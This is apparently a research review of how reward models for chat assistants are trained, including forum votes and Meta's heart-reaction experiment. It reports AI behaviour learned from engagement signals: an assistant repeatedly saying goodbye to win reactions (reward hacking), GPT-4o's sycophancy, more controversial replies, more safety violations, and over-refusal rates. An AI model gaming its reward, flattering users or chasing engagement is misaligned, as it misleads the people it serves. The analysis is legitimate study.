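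Keye-VL can discuss popularity. In one published example, its response explains why a comment became the top one under a video that tests whether a dog guards its food. The commenter had written in the dog's voice, worrying that the owner might bite, and the response attributes the comment's success to this comic reversal.

But a model can explain or predict popularity without rewarding it. Any large language model has been trained on a lot of text about what goes viral. Kuaishou could test whether the platform's videos affected the reward model's judgement by training two reward models on the same preference pairs, one starting from Keye-VL-preview and the other from a similar model that was not trained on the videos. Kuaishou's published comparisons do not include this test.

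Keye-VL also shares some staff with Kuaishou's recommenders. Guorui Zhou, a core contributor to the first Keye-VL, is the first author of the technical report on OneRec, Kuaishou's recommender. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) added Zhou as an author on the version of R1-Reward that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The recommendation paper *QARM V2* (2026) cites click-prediction work that Zhou published in 2019 and 2020 with Kun Gai, another core contributor to Keye-VL.

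This bears only weakly on the methods route. People who knew how to model engagement were involved in the projects, but R1-Reward's training method comes from research on reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. Nothing in the published method resembles the weighted sum of predicted actions used to rank a feed.

### BaseReward and the forum votes it left out

ByteDance's published model is closely related to Kuaishou's. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang et al., 2025) compares many ways of building a reward model for text and images, then combines the best choices into one model. Its co-lead authors are Yi-Fan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Haihua Yang of ByteDance. Zhang is also the first author of R1-Reward and a core contributor to Keye-VL.

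BaseReward was trained on 2.8 million preference pairs from seven datasets. About 2 million come from MMPR and 200,000 are the R1-Reward set, so both companies' models were also trained on the same public comparisons. Most of the rest comes from RLAIF-V and from text-only collections made for other open models. One smaller collection of 63,000 pairs draws partly on WildChat, a public archive of real conversations with ChatGPT.

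Before settling on this mixture, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each candidate dataset and tested all the models on the same questions. Each question came with two answers, one known to be better, so guessing would score about 50%. The experiment shows directly how much the choice of data can change what a reward model rewards.

| Training data | General preferences | Safety and bias | Avoiding invented details |
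|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward set | 62% | 38% | 78% |
| MMPR | 50% | 98% | 96% |
| RLAIF-V | 49% | 82% | 92% |
| OLMo 2 pairs (text only) | 62% | 85% | 58% |

The model trained on MMPR nearly always preferred the safe answer, but did no better than chance at picking the answer people liked more. The model trained on the R1-Reward set did better at this, but chose the worse answer more often than not on safety and bias.

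Training methods also affect the results. The original R1-Reward model was trained on that same dataset, but it writes a comparison before choosing, and it scored 99.6% on safety and bias. Zhang and colleagues think models of this kind draw on safety knowledge already in their base model.

These differences make the data route plausible, because if switching public datasets can change a reward model's judgement this much, adding a large set of likes might too. But none of the four datasets in the table contains likes, so the experiment cannot show which way likes would shift the scores.

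One dataset in the wider comparison, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), comes from a platform's records. It pairs comments on the same Reddit post and uses their votes to label the better one. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on 348,000 of these pairs. It chose the better answer 66% of the time on RewardBench, a widely used test for reward models, and 57% of the time on a second test, RM-Bench. A model trained on 63,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-rated answers, reached 84% and 70%. Zhang and colleagues left SHP out of BaseReward and suggest that datasets that helped this little lacked diversity or quality.

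ByteDance's researchers tried platform votes and rejected them for technical reasons, and did not mention concerns about engagement. Their result also depends on their tests, which cover conversation, safety, code and reasoning. A reward model that predicted Reddit votes perfectly would get little credit on those tests if Reddit users often vote for jokes. A company that chooses its data with such tests will tend to discard votes, whereas one that measures return visits might keep them. Alibaba, however, trained a model called WorldPM on forum votes.

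The tests would also miss most of the effects that an engagement objective might have, because they don't measure flattery or whether an answer encourages the user to keep chatting. RM-Bench comes closest. The worse answer in its hardest questions has the more attractive style, so a reward model that favors style over quality will score badly. The BaseReward design scored 69% across RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard questions when trained on all seven datasets.

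Zhang and colleagues also tried to correct for length by dividing each score by the logarithm of the answer's length, so that a long answer would need a higher raw score to win. This did not improve the results, and they dropped it. BaseReward therefore has no explicit safeguard against padding like the one Kuaishou gave its model.

It is unclear whether BaseReward has trained any ByteDance product. ByteDance's own multimodal model, Seed1.5-VL, uses a different type of reward model, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, compares two answers using a trusted reference answer and outputs "1" or "2".

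### Kuaishou's 2026 model

By June 2026 Kuaishou had moved much of its training to answers that a program or another AI model can check. In Kuaishou's *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the main judge for general training is Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B. It checks whether an answer has the right format and result, whether the reasoning is sound, and whether the answer agrees with verified solutions. Rules score narrower skills. When the task is to count the objects in a picture, for example, only the exact number earns the reward, so engagement has little opportunity to affect the score.

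Kuaishou includes "business-oriented data" in the general training and gives separate rewards for business tasks, but does not describe what earns them. The citation attached to the data is probably to a paper on moderating short videos, since Kuaishou's first Keye report cites one with the same lead author and year. Rewarding a model for spotting videos that break the rules has little to do with engagement. A reward for predicting which videos will do well would be more closely related, but it still would not be a reward for replies that keep people in a chat.

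### The disclosures side by side

| Company and model | Date | Data | Who supplied the labels | What earns a good score | Engagement logs disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou and universities: R1-Reward | 2025 (ICLR 2026) | About 200,000 public pairs | Human annotators for just over half; people and AI models for the rest | Matching the labellers' preferences | No |
| Kuaishou: reward model for Keye-VL 1.5 | 2025 | R1-Reward set, MMPR, the assistant's own answers, right answers from larger models | Human annotators and the makers of the public sets | Nine dimensions, including credibility, correctness, redundancy and relevance | No |
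| ByteDance and universities: BaseReward | 2025 (ICLR 2026) | 2.8 million pairs from seven datasets | The makers of those datasets | Matching their labels | No; the team tested Reddit votes and left them out |
| Kuaishou: judge for Keye-VL 2.0 (Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | 2026 | Public and in-house questions, including business data | Known answers, plus solutions that AI models checked | Correct format, result and reasoning | No; the business rewards are undefined |

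None of the four recipes lists clicks, likes, watch time or return visits as training data for judging answers. This is some evidence against the data route at these two companies, but its strength depends on what they would have been willing to publish. Kuaishou has disclosed using its own videos and product listings, and it released a test based on like counts. Since it evidently does not hide every use of platform data, its failure to mention likes in the preference pairs is some evidence that it did not use them there. But privacy and competition give companies more reason to withhold details about their users' behaviour than about their videos.

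The recipes also have gaps where behavioural data could fit. Kuaishou does not say how many Keye-VL-preview answers people labelled by hand for the reward model, or what instructions it gave the labellers. An instruction to prefer lively replies could push the model toward engagement even if the data contained no clicks. Kuaishou also trained the first Keye-VL on 90,000 text-only preference pairs from in-house sources, but does not explain who or what decided which answer was better. These pairs trained the policy without a reward model, so even a complete list of the reward model's data would omit them.

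A larger uncertainty is whether the published models resemble the ones the companies use to train their products. Meta has used heart reactions, an engagement signal, to train its assistant. Kuaishou and ByteDance could also keep reward models based on engagement signals private while publishing others built from public data.

The most useful disclosures for the goal route are about how a company chooses between versions. Kuaishou reports scores on public tests and ratings from its own annotators, who look for qualities such as correctness, relevance and fluency. It does not report retention or chat length, but the staff who decide what goes into the app may look at measures that the technical report leaves out.

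## Transfer tests: reward models trained on forum votes

ByteDance tried forum votes and left them out, but other developers have kept them. Companies have been more open about training assistants on upvotes, which forum members click to approve of a post or an answer, than on any other platform reaction. Researchers can test the data route directly by training a reward model on votes and then checking how it scores answers that never appeared on a forum.

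### Votes as a first stage of training

By 2021, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude assistants, was training reward models on millions of comparisons from public websites. Human judgements are expensive, and *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to use fewer of them. The method adds a stage called preference model pre-training, in which the reward model trains on the website comparisons after it has learned to write text and before it learns from human raters.

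| Source | The two texts in a pair | Which one counts as better | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites | Two answers to one question | The one with the higher vote score | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | Two comments at the same point in a discussion | The one with more upvotes | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | A passage before and after an editor undid suspected vandalism | The restored version | 1.4 million |

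For StackExchange, the vote score is the base-2 logarithm of one plus the number of upvotes, rounded to a whole number, plus one point if the asker accepted the answer. Answers with 7 and 9 upvotes both score 3, so they can't form a pair unless the asker accepted one of them. An answer with 15 upvotes scores 4 and beats both. The logarithm keeps small differences in popularity from counting as differences in quality.

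Askell and colleagues then trained the models, with and without the extra stage, on small sets of other comparisons, such as which of two summaries is better. With 500 pairs, the stage clearly raised the accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters. It still helped with 5,000 pairs, but less.

This transfer depended on the training method. Training on the pairs alone was usually worse than skipping the stage, which helped only when the model also learned to write the better text in each pair. Askell and colleagues suspect that comparisons alone teach superficial features such as length. Replacing the rankings with plain "good" and "bad" labels also helped, by about 5 percentage points with 500 pairs and 2 points with 5,000. They think this is because a model often has to unlearn a forum's detailed ranking when it moves to a new task. If so, later training on raters' judgements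 may erase some of what the model learned from the forum.

Anthropic later used the method in a general assistant. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes reward models trained on forum votes before they learned from paid workers' comparisons. Although Anthropic used this data, the paper warns about commercial systems that mix in objectives such as user engagement.

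### Reddit votes in open chat models

Anthropic kept its Reddit pairs private, but Stanford researchers released a similar dataset, SHP, which ByteDance later tested. SHP contains about 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit communities on subjects such as cooking, physics and legal advice.

Early comments collect more votes because more people see them. The Stanford team therefore used a pair only if the later comment had the higher score, since it must have overcome the disadvantage of being posted later. This deals with one kind of selection bias by discarding ambiguous pairs, whereas propensity weighting would keep them and adjust their influence.

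Reddit's public scores still distort the votes, because a high score attracts further upvotes. Stanford also cautions that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one. *Data Checklist* (2024) found that the lengths of two comments help predict which one wins, though they don't fully explain the result.

Several chat models learned from these votes:

- **StableVicuna.** Stability AI trained this chatbot's reward model on 348,718 SHP pairs, about two thirds of its preference data.
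- **Llama 2-Chat.** According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's collection of 2.9 million comparisons included 74,882 from SHP and just over a million from StackExchange. Meta sampled from these outside sources instead of using them all. It saw no harm from them and kept them, partly in the hope that more varied data would prevent reward hacking.

Open reward models were also trained on forum votes. About a quarter of the training pairs for the reward model in *UltraFeedback* (2023) came from SHP, and *RLHF Workflow* (2024) lists 93,301 SHP pairs in its training mixture. Forum votes have therefore helped train assistants, including one from Meta, which runs social networks but took these votes from other companies' sites.

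Meta also tested SteamSHP-XL, a reward model that the Stanford team had trained on SHP and Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. It predicted Reddit preferences correctly 75.7% of the time, but scored 52.8% on Meta's test of which chatbot answer people found more helpful, barely better than guessing. The test was hard, since GPT-4 scored 58.6% and Meta's helpfulness model 63.2%, but most of SteamSHP-XL's ability to predict Reddit preferences still did not transfer.

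On Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, SteamSHP-XL scored 34.2%, meaning it usually chose the more harmful answer. The Stanford team had not designed SHP to teach harmlessness. The forum votes may not be the cause, however, because training on Anthropic's helpfulness data can also push a model toward answering dangerous requests. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) still uses a smaller version of SteamSHP to measure how well training has worked.

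### WorldPM compares three forums

The largest study of forum votes is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University. The researchers collected posts from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora. For each post, they picked two replies at random and marked the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as better. On StackExchange, they counted the asker's acceptance as one extra upvote. They then fitted reward models to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

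The comparison used three copies of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on 800,000 pairs from one site. The table shows how often each picked the better answer on five benchmarks, where guessing would get about 50%. The last column comes from a follow-up experiment on Quora.

| Benchmark | Reddit | Quora | StackExchange | Quora, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human: choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots | 55.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 62.2 |
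| PPE-Objective: right and wrong answers to problems with known solutions | 59.4 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 62.9 |
| RMB: judgements by GPT-4, with human checks | 59.5 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 76.1 |
| RewardBench | 77.0 | 69.0 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
| RM-Bench | 60.7 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 74.4 |

Training on StackExchange votes gave the highest scores of any unfiltered source on every benchmark. These scores were also higher than those of ArmoRM, an openly released general-purpose reward model, on Chatbot Arena choices (62.8 against 60.2) and RMB, but lower on the other three benchmarks. A reward model can evidently learn a good deal about ordinary chat from votes on programming and mathematics answers.

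### What could explain the gap between forums

The reward model trained on Reddit votes scored 7.7 points lower on Chatbot Arena choices than the one trained on StackExchange votes. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of engagement, because the forums differ in several ways. Reddit is a social network, where votes may reward entertainment, while StackExchange is a moderated reference site. They also differ in their topics, the quality of their answers and what their members think a vote is for.

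A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board scored 62.9 on Chatbot Arena choices, and one trained only on its programming board scored 63.3, so topic makes little difference within StackExchange. Topic could still be a cause of the gap with Reddit, because even the most varied StackExchange boards consist of questions and moderated answers. Stanford found that a model trained on one subreddit predicts votes poorly on another when their topics are unrelated, such as cooking and cars. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Alibaba result, since predicting another community's votes is a different task from judging chatbot answers.

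The size of the vote margin also mattered little. Reward models trained on pairs separated by one or two votes predicted Chatbot Arena preferences about as well as those trained on pairs separated by eleven or more (63.1 against 62.5).

Wang and colleagues filtered Quora's pairs with an existing Qwen reward model, removing those in which the less popular answer scored higher. A model trained on the remaining pairs roughly matched the one trained on StackExchange, so much of Quora's disadvantage came from a subset of its votes. The published filtering tests don't cover Reddit, so its low score remains unexplained.

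Filtering also biases the data toward the preferences of the model used as the filter. When the team trained only on StackExchange pairs that the filter would have removed, the resulting models chose the better answer on RewardBench only 16% to 20% of the time. This is good evidence that the choice of votes can reverse a reward model's judgement, even when the website and the type of signal stay the same. Wang and colleagues regard the votes behind those pairs as real human preferences and decided against filtering them out.

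To isolate the effect of engagement, researchers could train one reward model on StackExchange votes and another on how long visitors spent reading the same answers, then test both on ordinary chatbot questions. Because the topics and answers would be identical, any difference between the models would come from the training signal.

### Why a vote differs from watch time

People have to judge an expert answer before they vote on it. Their votes include downvotes, which record disapproval. Copy logs lack these negative examples, which makes them hard to use. Most voters did not ask the question, so an answer gains little by flattering the asker. A short answer that solves the problem can also earn as many votes as a long one.

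Watch time builds up whether or not the viewer approves of the video. People may sit through a slow video waiting for the useful part, or keep watching on impulse, like the users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. A reward model trained to predict time spent would tend to favour answers that take longer to read, which on a help forum could be the confusing ones.

Votes can be impulsive too. People upvote jokes and opinions they already share, and askers may accept an answer because it flatters them. Norms also differ between communities. Reddit's AskHistorians, for instance, has strict moderation and expects citations. A like on a short video probably resembles a vote for a joke more than a vote for a correct proof. StackExchange's good results are therefore weak evidence about the effects of training on likes, and even weaker evidence about training on watch time.

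### Fifteen million pairs

The Alibaba team chose StackExchange as the best source, gathered about 15 million pairs from it, and trained Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters. During training, they measured the loss on twelve other test sets to see whether training on more votes improved the models' judgement elsewhere.

| Type of test | Examples | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
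| Detecting flawed answers | Replies with inserted errors, or well-written replies that miss the question | Loss fell steadily at all three sizes |
| Objective tasks | Mathematics, code, factual knowledge, following instructions | No gain at 1.5 billion parameters, mixed results at 7 billion, consistent gains at 72 billion |
| Subjective preference | Chatbot Arena choices, trained annotators' ratings, GPT-4's judgements | Loss soon stopped falling, and sometimes rose |

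More forum data thus made the models harder to fool with answers that merely look good, which should limit reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Longer answers tend to get more votes on StackExchange, and early in training the models exaggerated this tendency. They soon reached 82% accuracy on pairs where the longer answer had won, but only 57% on pairs where the shorter one had won. The second figure rose with further training, while the first held steady. When the team used the models to choose among 256 answers written by a chatbot, the chosen answers also got shorter on average as training went on. People and AI judges who like long answers would increasingly disagree with such a model, even if its other judgements improved.

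When the researchers adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one on most of the subjective tests, but more training data still didn't help. Results on the trained annotators' ratings also failed to improve, and style can't explain that because the adjustment barely changed them. Forum votes may contain little further information about what people want from a chatbot. Wang and colleagues suspect other conflicts of taste but leave the question open.

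The decline in length bias is still relevant to engagement, because training on 15 million pairs should have increased the bias if forum votes taught reward models to prefer padding. Like ByteDance's tests, though, these tests would miss flattery or attempts to prolong a conversation.

### From the reward model to the assistant

Most developers would use votes as a first stage, as Anthropic did, and then train on judgements of chatbot answers. The Alibaba team tried this with three public datasets. For the largest model, starting from the forum-trained version raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena choices by 1.9 points when the second stage had about 7,000 pairs, but by only 0.8 points when it had 800,000. On RM-Bench's coding questions, the gain shrank from 8.6 points to 1.3. Votes are therefore less useful to a company that already has many comparisons of its own.

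Wang and colleagues then tested the effect on a chatbot. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preference data, but only one had first been trained on forum votes. They used each to train QwQ-32B, Alibaba's reasoning model, by reinforcement learning. On the company's internal benchmarks, the version trained with the forum-vote reward model scored 7.9 points higher in coding, 5.0 in following instructions and 4.6 in creative writing. They highlight these results as gains of 4% to 8%. Gains were smaller in mathematics (2.3 points) and open-ended questions (1.1).

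This experiment is the strongest evidence for the data route in the work on forum votes. The two policies differed in whether their reward models had trained on platform records, and they answered differently on tasks well beyond the forum. But the change was an improvement by Alibaba's own measures, and nobody compared the two policies for sycophancy or for how long they kept users talking. The experiment also tested Alibaba's internal training process, not a named product, and used votes from StackExchange, not from Alibaba's own Taobao feed.

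### Other platform reactions in 2026

Wang and colleagues suggest social media as an untapped source of preference data. In 2026, several teams trained models on platform reactions, but mostly for the same kind of writing that had drawn the reactions. *LLUMI* (2026) turned Reddit votes into 4,390 preference pairs to train a model that writes supportive replies about mental health. *HotComment* (2026) evaluates how well models write popular comments. Neither paper tests a general-purpose reward model.

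In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used votes to train reward models and, through them, policies, but only for fiction. They trained a 32-billion-parameter reward model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used its verdicts to train smaller reward models, then used those to train models to write stories.

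The smaller judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on existing stories than those that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the large judge rated writers higher when they were trained with judges that answered at once. One writer trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803, on a scale like the one used for chess players, then fell to 501 as training continued. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference. Still, Raychev and colleagues give a reason for caution about the forum comparison, because a reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs may not predict what a policy will learn from it.

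The closest 2026 work on general tasks is *WildReward*, which trained reward models on feedback from real users' interactions, without preference pairs labelled by annotators. Its 4- and 8-billion-parameter models matched or beat conventional reward models on a group of benchmarks that included RewardBench and RM-Bench. This makes it more plausible that everyday user behaviour can produce a good general reward model, but none of these projects tested whether likes, comment counts or views can too.

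## Production tests in a general assistant: Meta's training on heart reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on users' reactions to the chatbot's own replies, rather than on forum votes for posts that people wrote for each other. Users of its assistant, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts, used it to train an assistant, and tested the result on live users. The team compared three versions that differed only in how much weight the hearts had in training, which makes this the most direct published test of an engagement signal in a general assistant.

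### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues doubt that hired raters, who follow researchers' guidelines, want the same things from a chatbot as ordinary users do. They looked for a user signal that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. Since they couldn't observe satisfaction directly, they measured retention instead, defined as whether a new user was active 8 to 14 days after first using Meta AI.

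Meta considered hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down, the last two of which OpenAI used in the GPT-4o update that it withdrew for sycophancy in 2025. A logistic regression estimated how the odds of returning varied with each reaction's share on a user's first day. When the share of hearts was ten percentage points higher, the odds of returning were 8% higher, an odds ratio of 1.08. The ratio was 1.05 for thumbs up and 0.93 for thumbs down. Odds are the chance of returning divided by the chance of not returning, so 8% higher odds mean a chance of returning that is less than 8% higher. If 30% of new users normally came back, a ratio of 1.08 would raise that to 31.6%.

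The regression controlled for how many prompts people sent on the first day and how often they generated images, but it doesn't show that hearts cause people to return. Someone who already likes the product, or who wants a companion more than a search tool, may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return. In that case, an assistant could receive more hearts without retaining any more users.

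Still, retention is a more defensible measure than chat length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed, return visits reflect people's considered judgement better than long sessions do. Meta used retention only to choose the signal and rewarded the policy for predicted hearts, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about the goal route.

### A reward model that predicts hearts

Users put a heart on about 0.1% of messages. A random sample of a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, so the team assembled 100,000 replies with a heart and 900,000 without. Each example includes the user's prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. The team trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on these examples to estimate the chance of a heart, and named it P[Love]. Its estimates are too high because hearts are a hundred times as common in the training set as in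 real chats. A reply with a real chance of 0.1% would score about 10%, but this doesn't change which of two replies scores higher.

Training also counted every reply without a heart as a negative example, the naive treatment that ImplicitRM was designed to replace. P[Love] can therefore predict hearts well and still be wrong about which replies people liked.

On 5,000 later conversations, P[Love] scored a randomly chosen reply that received a heart above one that didn't 85% of the time. But some conversations draw more hearts whatever the assistant writes, and P[Love]'s input includes the conversation as well as the reply. Some of its accuracy may therefore come from detecting friendly conversations, which doesn't help in choosing between two replies to the same message.

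Han and colleagues checked for this problem using Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. They kept one answer from each pair, labelled it good or bad, and trained a reward model on these single answers. It was only 3% less accurate at ranking pairs than a model trained in the usual way. This is reassuring about single answers in general, but a rater had judged every answer in that dataset, so the check doesn't cover cases where people react only at certain moments.

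P[Love] also has two weaknesses that Meta's team acknowledges. It tends to give low scores to valid refusals, since users rarely give a heart to a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team left the data mostly unfiltered and relied on a separate safety reward. P[Love] is also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and the team expected it to improve only tone and style.

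The team also tested whether P[Love] could predict the results of live tests. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average P[Love] score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests. They suggest blocking any release that would lower the predicted rate of hearts, alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. A company that did this would be selecting for an engagement signal even if it didn't use hearts in training. However, none of the ten versions had been directly optimized for hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

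### Borrowing from recommender systems

Han and colleagues say they drew inspiration from recommenders, and cite systems from YouTube, Facebook and ByteDance. Like Instagram's ranker, P[Love] predicts whether a person will take a particular action, and Meta weighs that prediction against other aims.

Meta combined the three aims differently from a feed, giving each reward model its own set of prompts. The reward models for helpfulness and safety had been trained on annotators' comparisons. The policy, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, generated four answers to each prompt and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in all three versions, while hearts had 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

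In a feed's weighted sum, an unfavorable prediction can cancel out a favorable one. Meta's training applied the heart and helpfulness rewards to separate prompts, so a charming but useless answer to a heart prompt was not penalized for being useless. The helpfulness reward could discourage such answers only indirectly, through what the policy learned on other prompts.

### What changed

Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three versions. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

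| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was in tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. When a user said thank you, the original version replied "No worries, take care!" and wished them a wonderful day, while a heart-trained version wished them a day "filled with joy, love, and positivity". Among the ten most common uses of the assistant, heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

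The team did not measure sycophancy, which is different from cheerfulness. For example, one reply that P[Love] scored highly uses street slang to tell a user that they can leave the thug life behind, which is warm but doesn't simply endorse how the person lives. The team also did not report whether the heart-trained versions made more factual errors, which would have been useful to know given P[Love]'s weakness on facts.

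Han and colleagues report drops in helpfulness of 4% and 16%. Percentages are misleading for Bradley-Terry scores, because adding 10 to every score would shrink the 16% drop to about 2% without changing the predicted preferences. The 16% drop is a difference of 0.25. If the scores are on the usual scale, raters would prefer the original version's answer to that of the version with the larger heart weight about 56% of the time, and to that of the version with the smaller weight 52% of the time.

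Training on hearts may not have caused all of this loss. As the team points out, putting more weight on one reward leaves less for the others. Meta could have separated the two explanations by training a fourth version with an unrelated reward, such as one for correct formatting, in place of hearts. If helpfulness fell just as far, the reduced weight on the other rewards would explain the loss.

Safety violations rose slightly, by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points, and the team gives no margins of error for these figures.

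### How reliable the heart counts are

For their significance tests, Han and colleagues assume one million prompts per version. At a rate of 0.1%, the original version would get 1,000 hearts, against 1,097 and 1,280 for the others. They calculate the margins of error as if every prompt were an independent trial. But Meta randomized users, and one user can send many prompts. If a few people who put hearts on everything happened to be assigned to the same group, its total would rise regardless of which version they used.

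Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows:

$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of prompts per user and ρ measures how alike one user's reactions are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The team reports neither. The 9.7% increase has a *p*-value of 0.034 and would stop being significant at the 5% level if the variance grew by about 17%. With ten prompts per user, a ρ of 0.02 would be enough to cause this. The 28% increase would remain significant until the variance was about nine times as large, which would take a ρ of nearly 0.9 with ten prompts per user. The 28% increase is therefore probably real, but the 9.7% increase could be chance.

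The breakdown by type of use is even less reliable. A use that accounted for a tenth of the hearts would have about 100 per version, so chance alone could produce a difference of 28% in either direction. The breakdown does have some support, since the largest gains came in the uses where hearts were most common in the training data.

None of this implies much about retention. A 28% increase on a base of 0.1% is 0.028 percentage points, whereas the odds ratio of 1.08 is for an increase of ten percentage points, more than 350 times as much. If hearts did cause people to return, and the regression measured hearts as a share of messages, the 28% increase would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02% (1.08^0.0028 ≈ 1.0002).

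### Why the assistant began to say goodbye

The version with the largest heart weight sometimes repeatedly said goodbye, usually when the user's message was unclear. In one published chat, the user types gibberish several times and gets a farewell each time. Both heart-trained versions also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question.

The team reports no visible reward hacking at the smaller weight. But in one of its examples comparing that version with the original, a user greets the assistant, which replies that it was nice chatting.

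People often leave a heart to end a conversation on a warm note. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Most of those goodbyes presumably went to people who were already leaving. If the logs contained few goodbyes to people who had just started a conversation, P[Love] had few examples from which to learn that these would not get hearts.

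This looks like selection bias. Users may like a friendly farewell no more than a good answer earlier in the chat, but be twice as likely to mark it with a heart. Inverse propensity weighting would then count each heart on a farewell half as much. But if users do like farewells more, this correction would introduce an error of its own. It isn't possible to tell from the hearts alone which explanation is right.

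The goodbyes also added few hearts. At the rates in the table, over a million replies, the version with the largest weight would write "bye" about 20,800 more times than the original and receive 280 more hearts. Even if every extra goodbye had the doubled chance of a heart, they would account for only about 21 of the 280. Most of the gain must have come from something else, probably the brighter tone.

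Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, and training on them produced an assistant that was quicker to end the conversation. A model that had learned to aim for longer use should have asked more follow-up questions, but this one asked fewer. It learned to recreate the circumstances in which people leave hearts. The published results don't include chat length or return visits, so it is unknown whether its chats became shorter. Ending quickly may even suit a user who already has what they came for.

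To fix this, Han and colleagues propose rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. The model would then be rewarded for saying goodbye when someone is leaving, but not when someone has just said hello.

### When the signal is a continued conversation

In an earlier experiment at Meta, the results depended heavily on the choice of signal. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used public chats with BlenderBot, a social chatbot that Meta released in 2022, to train small models to predict how a user would respond to a message. BlenderBot then wrote 20 candidate replies, and software kept the one with the best predicted response. In the table, net preference is the share of comparisons in which crowdworkers preferred the new reply, minus the share in which they preferred the original.

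| Response that the software selected for | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original BlenderBot) | – | 17% | 9% | 32.5% |
| Any reply at all | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
| At least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% | 46% |
| Joy, in at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% | 49% |

Selecting for any reply, which is close to a pure engagement objective, raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%. Pang and colleagues suggest that these messages may provoke people into writing back once more. Selecting for joy halved the share to 8.5%. All the percentages are multiples of half a point, which suggests about 200 messages per version. With so few messages, the rise could be due to chance, though the fall is harder to explain that way.

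All three signals made BlenderBot ask for information more often, whereas hearts had the opposite effect. This was true even of joy, which, like a heart, records a positive reaction. But joy counted only if the user continued the chat with a message of at least five words, while a heart needs no further message.

Selecting replies with the 20-word signal produced the ones crowdworkers liked most, even though more of them were unfriendly. Pang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label the behaviours, and its labels matched theirs more than 90% of the time. The experiment only selected among finished replies. Training a policy to optimise the same signals could shift its behaviour further.

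### Feedback in users' own words

In September 2025, Meta researchers published *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method that relies on what users write. In the ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, they found that 26.5% of user messages were further attempts at a request in which the user also stated or implied what was wrong with the last answer. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

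A complaint such as "add some numbers" provides far more information than the absence of a heart reaction. In one version of the method, a Llama model rewrites its answer to address the complaint, and the original and the rewrite become a preference pair. In another, the model writes 64 answers, an existing reward model ranks them using a summary of that user's past preferences, and the best and worst answers become the pair.

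The raw feedback was noisy, with some users sending harmful requests or contradicting themselves. Training on unfiltered rewrites improved results on held-out WildChat conversations by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 points after reward models had filtered out weak pairs. The training therefore still relied on conventional reward models to select feedback. In a study with ten participants, people preferred the trained models' answers to the original Llama's about 73% of the time.

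The summaries also give some reason to doubt that a taste for cheerfulness is widely shared. Jin and colleagues report that, in a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, 84.5% preferred a serious, formal tone and only 4.9% a casual, friendly and humorous one. These preferences were inferred from chat histories, and people who use ChatGPT for work may differ from people who chat inside a social app. But users react with hearts to only a small minority of messages, and a policy trained on those hearts uses the tone that earned them with everyone.

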